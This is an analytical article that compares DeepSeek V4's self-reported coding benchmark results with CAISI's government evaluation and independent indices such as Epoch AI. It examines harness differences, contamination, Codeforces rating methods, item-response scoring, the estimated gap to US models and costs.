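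The English announcement did not include this ranking. DeepSeek wrote there that V4 was "already driving" its in-house coding and described Pro's performance as "rivaling the world's top closed-source models". Readers of only the English version therefore got a more flattering picture of V4 than DeepSeek's engineers had given.

### Public coding tests

DeepSeek published these results on the preview's model card. All are percentages except the Codeforces rating. SWE-bench Pro is similar to SWE-bench Verified but harder, and SWE-bench Multilingual covers programming languages other than Python.

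| Benchmark | V4-Pro (Max) | Claude Opus 4.6 (Max) | GPT-5.4 (xHigh) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (High) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 93.5 | 88.8 | No score | 91.7 |
| Codeforces rating | 3206 | No score | 3168 | 3052 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.6 | 80.8 | No score | 80.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 55.4 | 57.3 | 57.7 | 54.2 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.2 | 77.5 | No score | No score |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 67.9 | 65.4 | 75.1 | 68.5 |

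Five of the 18 rival scores are missing, three of them for GPT-5.4. V4-Pro therefore leads only Claude and Gemini on LiveCodeBench, and only GPT and Gemini on Codeforces. DeepSeek said it left some cells blank for two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, because their services were too busy to respond. It gave no such reason for the blanks in the table above.

DeepSeek ran V4 in its own harness, which gave the model only two tools, for running commands and editing files. It mentions rerunning Claude and Gemini to match the settings only for the long-context tests, so some of the rival scores above may come from the companies that make those models, which would have used other harnesses.

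On SWE-bench Verified, three of the four models scored within 0.2 points of one another, and the fourth has no score. The benchmark has 500 problems, so Opus 4.6's lead over V4-Pro is one problem. SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench separate the models better. V4-Pro was about two points behind both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, it beat Opus 4.6 but was seven points behind GPT-5.4.

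GLM-5.1's developers had found faults in the environments in which some Terminal-Bench tasks run. DeepSeek acknowledged this but reported its score on the original set for consistency. V4-Pro scored about 72 on a verified subset of the tasks, and its rivals' scores might rise on that subset too.

DeepSeek's results also contradict its release note, which called V4-Pro the open-source state of the art in agentic coding. On SWE-bench Pro, Kimi K2.6 scored 58.6 and GLM-5.1 scored 58.4, both about three points above V4-Pro. Kimi K2.6 was also half a point ahead on SWE-bench Multilingual. V4-Pro led the open models by only 0.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 1.2 points on Terminal-Bench. The technical report more accurately describes V4-Pro as comparable to Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 at agentic coding, with all three behind closed models.

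### How DeepSeek calculates a Codeforces rating

V4 did not compete on Codeforces. DeepSeek estimated how it would have done in 14 past contests from the site's top division, which took place between May and November 2025 and had 114 problems in total. The calculation works as follows:

1. The model writes 32 solutions to each problem.
2. The engineers pick 10 of the 32 at random and treat them as a series of submissions in random order.
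3. A set of tests, written by specialists, checks each submission.
4. If one passes, the model gets the median score of the human contestants who solved the same problem after the same number of failed attempts.
5. The total for all the problems gives the model a place in the contest, and Codeforces' usual formula turns that place into a rating.
6. DeepSeek averages the rating over all the possible choices and orders of submissions, and then over the 14 contests.

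Extra attempts help a lot under this system. Suppose only 8 of the model's 32 solutions to a problem are correct, so that a single attempt would succeed 25% of the time. The chance that at least one of the 10 submissions is correct is:

$$1-\binom{24}{10}\Big/\binom{32}{10}\approx 0.97$$

The model would solve that problem in 97% of the simulated contests, although with a lower score whenever its first attempt failed. This is a fair way to simulate a contest, since human contestants can also resubmit. But a programmer who asks an agent to fix a bug usually wants the first attempt to work, and may not have a complete set of tests to catch incorrect fixes.

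The method also doesn't account for V4's speed. Contestants normally earn fewer points the longer they take, but V4 gets the median human's score however long it reasons. The contests were several months old when DeepSeek released the preview, so V4 may have trained on some of the problems or on published solutions, as may GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

V4-Pro's rating of 3206 would put it 23rd among human contestants, according to the technical report. It leads GPT-5.4 by only 38 points. On a rating scale like this one, a player with that lead should finish ahead of the other about 55% of the time. DeepSeek describes V4 as comparable to GPT-5.4 in programming contests and says this is the first time an open model has matched a closed one in them.

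### Why V4 did better in contests than in agent work

A contest problem contains everything the model needs to know, so the model can make progress just by reasoning for longer. Software can also check the answer, which makes such problems convenient for reinforcement learning. In agentic coding, much of the necessary information is in files that the model has not opened. More reasoning can help it decide where to look, but it still has to open the files to learn what they contain. An early misunderstanding can also spoil all the work that follows.

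DeepSeek's results at different levels of reasoning effort fit this explanation. These are V4-Pro's percentages:

| Benchmark | Non-think | High | Max | Gain from Non-think to Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 56.8 | 89.8 | 93.5 | 36.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 59.1 | 63.3 | 67.9 | 8.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 73.6 | 79.4 | 80.6 | 7.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 69.8 | 74.1 | 76.2 | 6.4 |
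| SWE-bench Pro | 52.1 | 54.4 | 55.4 | 3.3 |

Reasoning added 37 points on LiveCodeBench but only three to nine on the agentic tests. Part of this difference arises because, on LiveCodeBench, DeepSeek limited the model to a context of 8,000 tokens in Non-think mode, compared with 384,000 at Max. An agent with reasoning switched off can also run its program, read the error message and try again, which gives it some of the benefit of reasoning.

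V4-Flash shows the same pattern. At Max effort, it scored 91.6 on LiveCodeBench, two points below Pro, and its Codeforces rating of 3052 equalled Gemini 3.1 Pro's. On Terminal-Bench, it scored 56.9, 11 points below Pro. Long reasoning made up for most of Flash's smaller size on contest problems, but not on practical terminal work.

These difficulties explain how DeepSeek could reach the top in contests without reaching it in agent work. They don't explain why GPT-5.4 did better than V4-Pro on Terminal-Bench, since GPT-5.4 faced them too. The scores of the official versions, covered below, suggest that the preview had not had enough training for agent tasks.

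### Judging the claim against January's models

The strongest competing models available to the employees in January were Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In DeepSeek's own results, the preview was about level with Opus 4.5 or slightly behind. It passed one fewer task than Opus 4.5 on the R&D Coding Benchmark, and its 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified is just below the 80.9% reported for Opus 4.5 in November.

The technical report states that V4-Pro at Max did better than GPT-5.2 on standard reasoning benchmarks, a category that includes LiveCodeBench and Codeforces, but the results tables have no column for GPT-5.2. DeepSeek published no comparison with GPT-5.2 on agentic coding.

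"Claude" and "GPT" might also have meant weaker models, and V4 did much better against those. In its December paper on V3.2, DeepSeek compared that model with Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on four public coding benchmarks. The V4-Pro preview scored higher on all four than either rival had in that paper. The tests were not identical, but some of the leads are very large. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, V4-Pro scored 67.9, compared with 42.8 for Sonnet 4.5 and 35.2 for GPT-5.

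The employees may well have been thinking of Sonnet 4.5, since DeepSeek compared its models with it in the December paper, the R&D Coding Benchmark and the Chinese announcement. If they meant Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, the claim was very probably true. But DeepSeek also used Opus 4.5 in its private tests of both coding and Chinese writing. On the hardest writing prompts, Opus 4.5 won 52.0% of comparisons and V4-Pro won 45.9%. The employees could therefore also have tested V4 against Opus 4.5 in January.

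### Judging it against April's models

By the time of the preview, V4 was competing with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In contest programming, it beat the rivals for which DeepSeek gave scores, but Opus, GPT or both scored higher on each of the four agentic tests. So a general claim that V4 was better at coding than Claude and GPT would have been wrong in April.

DeepSeek's comparison also left out the newest rivals. Codersera, a company blog, gives Claude Opus 4.7 87.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 64.3% on SWE-bench Pro, seven and nine points above V4-Pro. Verdent, another company blog, gives Opus 4.7 the same SWE-bench Pro score and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, about 15 points above V4-Pro. Verdent is not a careful source, since it wrongly states that DeepSeek had published no comparable scores on those two tests. But even if these figures are a few points too high, the newest Claude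 and GPT models were well ahead of V4 at agentic coding.

DeepSeek acknowledged in its technical report that V4 "falls marginally short" of the closed models GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in reasoning (quoted in Fortune, 2026). From this, DeepSeek estimated that it was about 3 to 6 months behind the frontier. The release dates of the GPT models give a slightly shorter range. If V4 was better than GPT-5.2, released on 11 December, and worse than GPT-5.4, released on 5 March, it was between 50 and 134 days behind.

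The estimate covers reasoning, which in DeepSeek's tables includes mathematics, science and contest programming. It does not cover agentic coding, for which DeepSeek says in its technical report only that V4-Pro was "slightly worse" than the leading closed models. Using its own set of tests, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put the gap between US and Chinese models at roughly eight months.

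None of these results can settle the January claim. They come from a later version of V4, and the employees' tasks and the exact models they compared it with are still unknown. Outsiders can test the released weights, but only DeepSeek has the early January version. To settle the claim, DeepSeek would have to publish that version's scores, the names of the rival models, and the settings used for each model.

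### The official versions in August

DeepSeek's scores rose sharply between the preview and the official versions. The figures below come from the company's model card for V4-Pro-0813, as reproduced in Unsloth's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026) lists the same figures. DSBench-FullStack and DSBench-Hard are DeepSeek's internal benchmarks. DSBench-FullStack covers developing both the part of an application that users see and the server software behind it, and DSBench-Hard contains difficult problems for coding agents. DeepSWE also tests coding agents, and NL2Repo is the repository-building test mentioned earlier.

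| Benchmark | V4-Pro preview | V4-Pro-0813 | V4-Flash-0731 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 72.1 | 87.9 | 82.7 | 85.0 | 88.0 | 88.3 |
| DeepSWE | 12.8 | 62.7 | 54.4 | 58.0 | 70.0 | 67.5 |
| NL2Repo | 38.5 | 61.5 | 54.2 | 69.7 | No score | No score |
| DSBench-FullStack | 41.8 | 71.1 | 68.7 | 71.6 | 77.2 | 73.7 |
| DSBench-Hard | 31.1 | 67.2 | 59.6 | 71.7 | 68.3 | 63.0 |

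V4-Pro's score more than doubled on DSBench-Hard and nearly quintupled on DeepSWE. Flash's DeepSWE score rose from 7.3 to 54.4, though DeepSeek changed only its post-training. This is good evidence that the preview's weakness at agent work came mostly from its post-training rather than its size or design.

The harness may account for some of the gain. DeepSeek ran the official V4-Pro at Max effort in the "minimal mode" of its own new harness, and the model card does not state whether the preview or the Claude models ran in the same one. Huxiu's *DeepSeek V4 Pro正式版“V5”，但鹈鹕测试翻车了* (2026) attributes the official Flash's high scores to both the model and DeepSeek's harness. It adds that outside testers' scores for the official Pro were lower than DeepSeek's.

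The April score of 67.9 also came from a different version of Terminal-Bench, so it isn't directly comparable with the 87.9 on version 2.1. The preview scored 72.1 on version 2.1, which makes the gain about 16 points.

The V4 preview looks worse on the newer tests than it did in April. It was level with Claude on SWE-bench Verified then, but on DeepSWE it scored 12.8 and Opus 4.8 scored 58.0. Opus 4.8 came out five weeks after the preview, so newer technology probably doesn't explain most of the 45-point gap. SWE-bench Verified had probably become too easy to show how far behind V4 was on harder work.

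The official V4-Pro was near the top among its August rivals, but not first. It beat Opus 4.8 on Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE and lost to it on the other three tests, though by only half a point on DSBench-FullStack. It trailed Fable 5 by 0.1 to 7.3 points on all four tests for which both have scores. Kimi K3, another Chinese model, beat V4-Pro on three of those four.

The model card has no GPT column, so the DSBench results in August compare V4 with Claude but not with GPT, as the R&D Coding Benchmark did in April. But *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* had compared the official Flash with a version of GPT-5.6.

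## CAISI's evaluation

CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, evaluated the V4-Pro preview in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May, a week after the release. CAISI (2026) called V4 the most capable Chinese model it had tested, as it had Kimi K2 Thinking the previous November. It estimated that V4 was about eight months behind the best US models. By DeepSeek's own scores, V4 had looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. In CAISI's tests, it performed more like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025.

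V4 scored below Opus 4.6 on both of CAISI's coding tests, by 5 points on one and 16 on the other. CAISI did not publish scores for Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, V4's strongest rivals in January, so its results are only indirect evidence about the January claim.

### How CAISI ran the models

CAISI ran V4 on rented cloud servers with Nvidia's H200 and B200 chips instead of DeepSeek's service. It followed DeepSeek's recommended settings, including the system prompt and context length. It also set the reasoning effort to maximum and let the model keep its earlier reasoning during a task.

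A mistake in the set-up could have lowered V4's scores without anyone noticing. To check for one, CAISI repeated a test for which DeepSeek had already published a score, the science questions of GPQA Diamond. CAISI got 90.4%, and DeepSeek had reported 90.1%. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a July report on another Chinese model, gives the more exact figures used here. The close match is good evidence that V4 was working properly when it answered questions. But GPQA is a multiple-choice test that needs no tools, so the check could not have revealed a problem with the way V4 ran commands in the agent tests.

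In those tests, every model used the same simple harness, the ReAct agent in Inspect, which is testing software from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The model thinks about the task, runs a command, reads the result and repeats until it finishes or uses up its budget. CAISI set the budget at 500,000 "weighted tokens" for SWE-bench Verified and a million for its other two agent tests. It calculates them as follows:

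$$\text{weighted tokens}=O+0.23\,U+0.02\,T$$

$O$ is the number of tokens the model writes, and $U$ is the number of new tokens it reads. $T$ is its total input, which counts text again each time the agent resends it. An agent that writes 200,000 tokens, reads 300,000 new tokens and has a total input of 5 million tokens uses 200,000 + 69,000 + 100,000 = 369,000 weighted tokens.

DeepSeek's own coding tests let V4 work for longer than CAISI's did, with a limit of 500 steps. An agent that took all 500 steps with an average prompt of 100,000 tokens would use 50 million input tokens. The input alone would count as a million weighted tokens, twice CAISI's budget for SWE-bench Verified. Neither organisation has published how long V4's sessions were, so it is unclear how often CAISI's budget cut them short.

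### The scores

CAISI used nine benchmarks from five domains. Two of them, PortBench and the "semi-private" set of ARC-AGI-2, were held out. All four models ran at their highest reasoning effort.

| Domain | Benchmark | V4-Pro preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% | 73% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 44% | 60% | 78% | 41% |
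| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% (partly estimated) | 46% | 71% | 32% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | 46% | 63% | 79% | No score |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% | 87% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% | 90% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% | 93% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% | 92% |
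| All domains | Overall score | 800 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 1260 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 |

V4 beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks: FrontierScience and all three mathematics tests. Those leads are small, and the mathematics tests have only 30 to 58 problems each. V4 trailed by the most on abstract reasoning, PortBench and cybersecurity.

CTF-Archive-Diamond contains 285 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a deliberately vulnerable program. CAISI ran V4 on only some of them and estimated its overall result with the statistical model explained below. Two months later, the July report still gave V4's score as an estimate, 32%, with no margin of error.

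ARC-AGI-2 consists of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps the semi-private set off the internet, though a few outside parties may have seen it. GPT-5.4 mini has no score because CAISI had technical problems with that run. CAISI averages results differently from the foundation, so its figures do not match those on the official leaderboard.

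In the July report, CAISI gives V4's scores as 73.6 ± 2.8 on SWE-bench Verified and 43.8 ± 5.4 on PortBench. These margins appear to be standard errors. If Opus 4.6's margins were about as large as those of other models with similar scores, V4 trailed it by about one and a half standard errors on SWE-bench Verified and nearly two and a half on PortBench. The first gap could easily be chance, but Opus 4.6 was very probably better at the PortBench tasks.

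### What PortBench measures

PortBench tests whether a model can port a command-line tool, a program run by typing commands, from one programming language to another. The model receives a working version and has to write a new one that behaves the same way. CAISI then runs the new version on test cases the model has not seen and reports the percentage it passes.

A ported tool that handles ordinary input but fails on unusual options gets partial credit, so V4's 44% does not mean that it successfully ported 44% of the tools. CAISI says it reports the "maximum" percentage, but does not say whether this is the best of several attempts or the highest score reached during a single attempt.

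The tests are hidden because an agent that can see them can write code just to pass them. *RepoMod-Bench* (2026), a similar benchmark with 21 real software projects in eight languages, was designed to address this problem. Its tests check a program's external behavior, so the same tests work for any programming language. Suppose the original tool treats "apple" and "Apple" as the same word when sorting a list, and the new one does not. A hidden test with mixed capitals would catch the mistake, even if every example the model had tried gave the right answer.

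Porting tasks are less ambiguous than many coding tests because the original program defines the correct behaviour. But porting is only one kind of programming, and a high score does not show that a model can design a new feature or understand a vague bug report. PortBench also cannot confirm the January report's claims about long coding prompts, because CAISI has not published the size of the tools.

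PortBench also ranks the US models differently from SWE-bench Verified. In the July report, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87% on SWE-bench Verified, six points above GPT-5.5, but 61% on PortBench, 17 points below GPT-5.5 and almost the same as Opus 4.6. V4 therefore trailed the best GPT model in porting by about twice as much as it trailed Claude.

### How CAISI combines the scores

CAISI calculates the overall score with item response theory, a method psychologists developed for exams. The method uses all students' answers to estimate how difficult each question is and how able each student is, whereas a simple average treats all questions alike. In CAISI's evaluation, the AI models are the students and the benchmark tasks are the questions.

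Model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$, and task $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$. The chance that the model solves the task is:

$$p_{ij}=\sigma(\theta_i-\delta_j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of success is 50%. The chance approaches 100% as ability rises above difficulty and 0% as it falls below. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. Each domain has the same weight, and so does each benchmark within a domain. The models do not all need to have taken the same tests, because the tests they share put them on a common scale.

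CAISI then converts the abilities into points on a scale like the one for chess ratings. A 200-point lead roughly triples the odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), and a 400-point lead multiplies them by ten.

V4 has 800 points. If it solves a task half the time, Opus 4.6, with 999 points, should solve the same task about three times in four, because a 199-point lead makes its odds about 3 to 1. GPT-5.5 leads V4 by 460 points, which makes its odds about 14 to 1 and its success rate 93%.

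Tripling the odds changes the success rate much less on very easy and very hard tasks:

| V4's chance of solving a task | Opus 4.6's chance |
|---|---|
| 5% | 14% |
| 50% | 76% |
| 95% | 98% |

On a benchmark with equal numbers of these three kinds of task, V4 would score 50% and Opus 4.6 about 63%. A large lead on CAISI's scale can therefore correspond to a benchmark gap of only about 13 points.

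The margins of error on the overall scores are 95% confidence intervals. V4 trails Opus 4.6 by far more than this uncertainty could account for. Its 51-point lead over GPT-5.4 mini is small enough that it could be due to the uncertainty in the scores, so CAISI's results do not show which of those two models is more capable overall.

### The eight-month gap and the January claim

To express the gap in months, CAISI plots each model's overall score against its release date and fits one trend line to the leading US models and another to the leading Chinese ones. The horizontal distance between the lines shows how long the Chinese models take to match the US ones, which CAISI estimates at roughly eight months. This agrees with the comparison with GPT-5, which had about the same ability as V4 and came out about eight months earlier.

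Statistical error has little effect on this estimate. If GPT-5 scored about 800, the US frontier rose by about 460 points in the eight months to GPT-5.5, or nearly 60 points a month. At that rate, V4's 28-point margin of error equals about two weeks of progress. The choice of benchmarks could change the estimate by much more.

If V4 was only about as capable as GPT-5 in late April, it was probably less capable overall than Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which came out three to four months after GPT-5. The July report supports this for GPT-5.2. CAISI found GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, similar to GPT-5.2 in overall ability and said it was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June. V4 was already out, so CAISI presumably rated it lower than GLM-5.2. However, the July tests did not include ARC-AGI-2, so the two evaluations' overall scales are not identical.

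But the January claim was about coding, which accounts for only part of V4's overall deficit. A simple average of the scores within each domain puts V4 behind Opus 4.6 by 17 points in abstract reasoning, 14 in cybersecurity and 10.5 in software engineering, and slightly ahead in the other two domains. Software engineering therefore makes up about a quarter of the combined deficit in the three domains where V4 trailed. Cybersecurity arguably counts as coding too, since breaking into a program requires understanding its code, and CAISI itself counted both as "coding" in July. Including it raises the share to nearly 60%.

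The coding scores are more consistent with the employees' claim than the eight-month figure is. V4 did about as well on SWE-bench Verified and PortBench as GLM-5.2, which scored 75% and 42% respectively and which CAISI considered similar to GPT-5.2. GLM-5.2's overall score also depends on other subjects, so this does not show that V4 matched GPT-5.2 at coding, but it does mean that V4's lower overall rating is not good evidence that it was worse at coding.

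The evidence is less favourable to V4 in the comparison with Claude. Opus 4.6 came out in February, so the employees could not have tested it. But Claude's PortBench score hardly changed between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8. If it also changed little between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, V4 would have lost to Opus 4.5 by a similar margin. CAISI's results are easiest to reconcile with the January claim if the employees used weaker versions of Claude and GPT. Even then, the comparison with GPT-5 suggests a draw rather than a clear win, at least across all five domains.

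### Why DeepSeek's results were better

The two organisations mostly used different tests. DeepSeek's technical report did not include ARC-AGI-2, PortBench or CTF-Archive-Diamond, the three tests on which V4 did worst against the US models in CAISI's evaluation. It did include contest programming, V4's best coding skill, which CAISI did not test. Both organisations could therefore have measured V4 accurately and still reached different conclusions about how it compared with its rivals.

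That does not explain SWE-bench Verified, which both of them used:

| SWE-bench Verified | V4-Pro preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's results table | 80.6% | 80.8% | 0.2 points |
| CAISI | 74% | 79% | 5 points |

Opus 4.6 scored about two points lower in CAISI's test than in DeepSeek's table, while V4 scored about seven points lower. CAISI says its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in system prompt, harness and token budget. Some of these differences could have hurt V4 more than Opus 4.6, because DeepSeek had tested V4 in its own harness and a model that reasons at length uses up a token budget quickly. V4's 73.6% in CAISI's test happens to equal its score in DeepSeek's harness with reasoning switched off.

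Chance may also have contributed. V4 and GLM-5.2 had similar scores on SWE-bench Verified, but V4's margin of error was larger, which suggests that CAISI ran V4 on fewer of the 489 problems.

CAISI's and DeepSeek's scores for V4 on GPQA Diamond, which needs no harness, were within half a point of each other. This makes the agent set-up a more likely cause of their disagreement elsewhere than a general fault in how CAISI ran the model.

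Contamination is another possible explanation for V4's better results on public tests. A benchmark is contaminated when models have seen its problems or solutions in training, which can raise their scores without making them better programmers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) called that benchmark "increasingly contaminated" two months before the V4 preview and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. But OpenAI later reported that scores on the public part of SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

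V4 scored 30 points lower on PortBench than on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.4 mini dropped by 32 points, Opus 4.6 by 19 and GPT-5.5 by three. One would expect a drop like V4's if it had trained on SWE-bench Verified's public problems, but PortBench may simply be a harder test that separates weaker models from stronger ones. V4's drop is not unusual for a model with its SWE-bench Verified score, so it is weak evidence that DeepSeek's training data was contaminated and no evidence that DeepSeek trained on the problems deliberately.

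V4 scored lower on SWE-bench Verified in CAISI's evaluation than in DeepSeek's. The harness and the budget are better explanations for this gap than contamination, which cannot account for it because both evaluations used the same public problems.

### Cost compared with GPT-5.4 mini

V4 did better on cost. CAISI compared it with GPT-5.4 mini on seven benchmarks and found V4 cheaper on five of them. Depending on the benchmark, V4 cost between 53% less and 41% more. CAISI used these prices:

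| Price per million tokens | V4-Pro preview | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Repeated input, from the cache | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

New input cost more than twice as much with V4 as with GPT-5.4 mini, but output was cheaper and repeated input, which is read from a cache, cost about a fifth as much. Which model is cheaper therefore depends on the task. An agent that reads 200,000 new tokens, rereads 5 million from the cache and writes 100,000 would cost $0.77 with V4 and $0.98 with GPT-5.4 mini. A single question about a 200,000-token document, with a 2,000-token answer, would cost about $0.35 with V4 and $0.16 with GPT-5.4 mini. These examples assume that both models use the same number of tokens. In practice they don't, so CAISI measured how many each model used.

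The comparison covers only tasks that both models solved, so that a model does not look cheap because it stopped early, but this also leaves out tasks that only one model could solve. CAISI excluded ARC-AGI-2 because the GPT-5.4 mini run failed, and PortBench because CAISI's method for comparing costs cannot yet handle partial credit. SWE-bench Verified was therefore the only software engineering test in the comparison.

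CAISI compared V4 with GPT-5.4 mini because it was the only US model that was neither significantly worse on public benchmarks nor significantly more expensive per token. This is a reasonable way to find a close substitute, but a model with a higher price per token can still be cheaper for a whole task if it needs fewer tokens. The comparison also leaves out other Chinese models, which many buyers of V4 would have considered.

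DeepSeek's 75% discount had already begun when CAISI published its results, so the V4 prices it used were out of date. If the discount applied equally to all three prices, V4 would have been 65% to 88% cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on all seven benchmarks.

### Objections to CAISI's results

The most detailed criticism came two weeks later from Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, a newsletter about open models. They attributed V4's low overall score to three benchmarks and objected that CAISI had estimated part of the CTF-Archive-Diamond result, kept PortBench private, and scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard.

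The domain averages above support their point about where the gap came from, but that does not make the gap an error. Nearly every model tested scored above 90% in mathematics, so only the harder tests could show much difference between V4 and its rivals. The partial estimate in cybersecurity is a better reason for caution, because V4's result for the whole domain rests on that one benchmark. UK AISI, which also tested V4-Pro's cyber skills, put leading open models four to seven months behind closed ones, according to The Decoder. CAISI's estimate was longer, at eight months, but it covers all five domains.

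Brand and Lambert also objected to the simple harness. People normally use coding models in tools such as Claude Code or OpenCode, and developers train their models to work in them. They argued that simple set-ups make porting software look impossible, although developers had recently ported Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust, with a million lines of changes. CAISI used one harness and fixed budgets to make the models comparable. That makes sense for comparing the models themselves, but a programmer choosing between them would rather know how each performs in its best harness. The Bun example is also a weaker objection than it sounds, because GPT-5.5 passed 78% of the PortBench tests with the same simple harness.

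Outsiders cannot check the PortBench scores. CAISI has a good reason to keep the tasks secret, because future models could train on them if they were released. But it could publish the number of tools, the languages and a few retired examples without revealing the tasks still in use. In May, CAISI promised an in-depth description of PortBench and a fuller account of its statistical method. The July report added the explanation of the hidden tests and more detail on the trend lines. NIST's list of CAISI publications in early December includes no separate paper on PortBench or the statistical method. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published in July, still referred readers to earlier reports for the method.

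PortBench is the only one of the nine benchmarks that CAISI both built and keeps private. The ARC Prize Foundation, not the government, controls the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The other seven benchmarks are public, including, according to CAISI, CTF-Archive-Diamond, which it built. Since V4's weights are also public, other researchers can repeat those seven tests.

Another concern is that CAISI works for a government that regards DeepSeek as a rival. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, says its official tasks include evaluating "adversary" systems and working to ensure US dominance of international standards. When it evaluated earlier DeepSeek models in September 2025, CAISI announced that they lagged behind US models in performance,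 cost, security and adoption.

CAISI's main answer is that it committed to the benchmarks in advance instead of choosing them by their results. This rules out dropping tests after V4 had done well on them, but not choosing kinds of test on which US models were already known to be strong. CAISI has not published a dated record of the commitment. One of its charts shows only benchmarks on which V4 lagged behind the US models, but the full table includes the four on which V4 beat Opus 4.6. CAISI also reported that V4 was usually cheaper than its closest US substitute, although it had criticised DeepSeek on cost seven months earlier. An agency willing to distort its results to hurt DeepSeek would probably have left those findings out.

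Public leaderboards show a gap of less than eight months, or a steady gap where CAISI's chart shows a widening one. Brand and Lambert cite Epoch AI's index, which uses a similar statistical method on different benchmarks and has put the gap at three to seven months since R1. DeepSeek's own estimate in *DeepSeek-V4* was three to six months. Both ranges are below CAISI's estimate. Leaderboards rely more on public tests, so contamination could make the gap look smaller than it is, while CAISI's harness could make it look larger. The two newsletter writers also disagree, with Brand placing the best open models closer to the closed ones than Lambert does.

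CAISI's evaluation applies only to the April preview. The V4 scores in the July report match those from May to within rounding, so CAISI probably copied them rather than testing the model again. NIST's December list includes later work on GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 but no evaluation of the official V4-Pro. In DeepSeek's tests, that version was far better at agentic coding than the preview, so the preview's 44% on PortBench may be much lower than the official version would score.

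## Other independent tests

Several testing companies, research groups and working programmers also tested V4. On the one index that includes its strongest January rivals, the V4-Pro preview tied with Claude Opus 4.5 and scored below GPT-5.2. On long programming tasks, it did far worse than the Claude and GPT models of spring 2026. The official versions were clearly better, but neither outperformed the best Claude and GPT models then on sale.

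### Overall capability

Epoch AI gives these scores on its index of general capability:

| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 146.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 149.6 |
| V4-Pro preview | April 2026 | 149.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.6 |
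| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 156.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 156.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158.6 |

This is the most direct independent comparison with the models available in January, and it suggests that V4 had caught up with the best Claude of that month but not the best GPT. The tie with Opus 4.5 is uncertain, because V4-Pro's confidence interval runs from 146.9 to 156.9, which also includes the scores of GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.7. The index measures general capability, so it can't settle a claim about coding.

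Artificial Analysis tested both previews on the day they came out. Its *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026) reports scores of 52 for V4-Pro and 47 for V4-Flash on the company's Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests. V4-Pro scored ten points higher than V3.2 but two lower than Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A comparison site's page, *Model matchup*, lists GPT-5.5 at 60.2 and V4-Pro at 52. Epoch AI also ranks Kimi K2.6 above V4-Pro, so V4 was not the best open model of April on either index.

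Artificial Analysis has a separate coding index, which would be more useful here if its scores were comparable over time. *DeepSeek V4 Pro (Reasoning, Max Effort)*, a page on another benchmark site, gives the preview 47.5 for coding but lists no rival scores. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 scored about 60 in December, but the index may have changed since then. Artificial Analysis did revise its Intelligence Index, on which the V4-Pro preview scored 52 in April and 44 in July, although the model had not changed.

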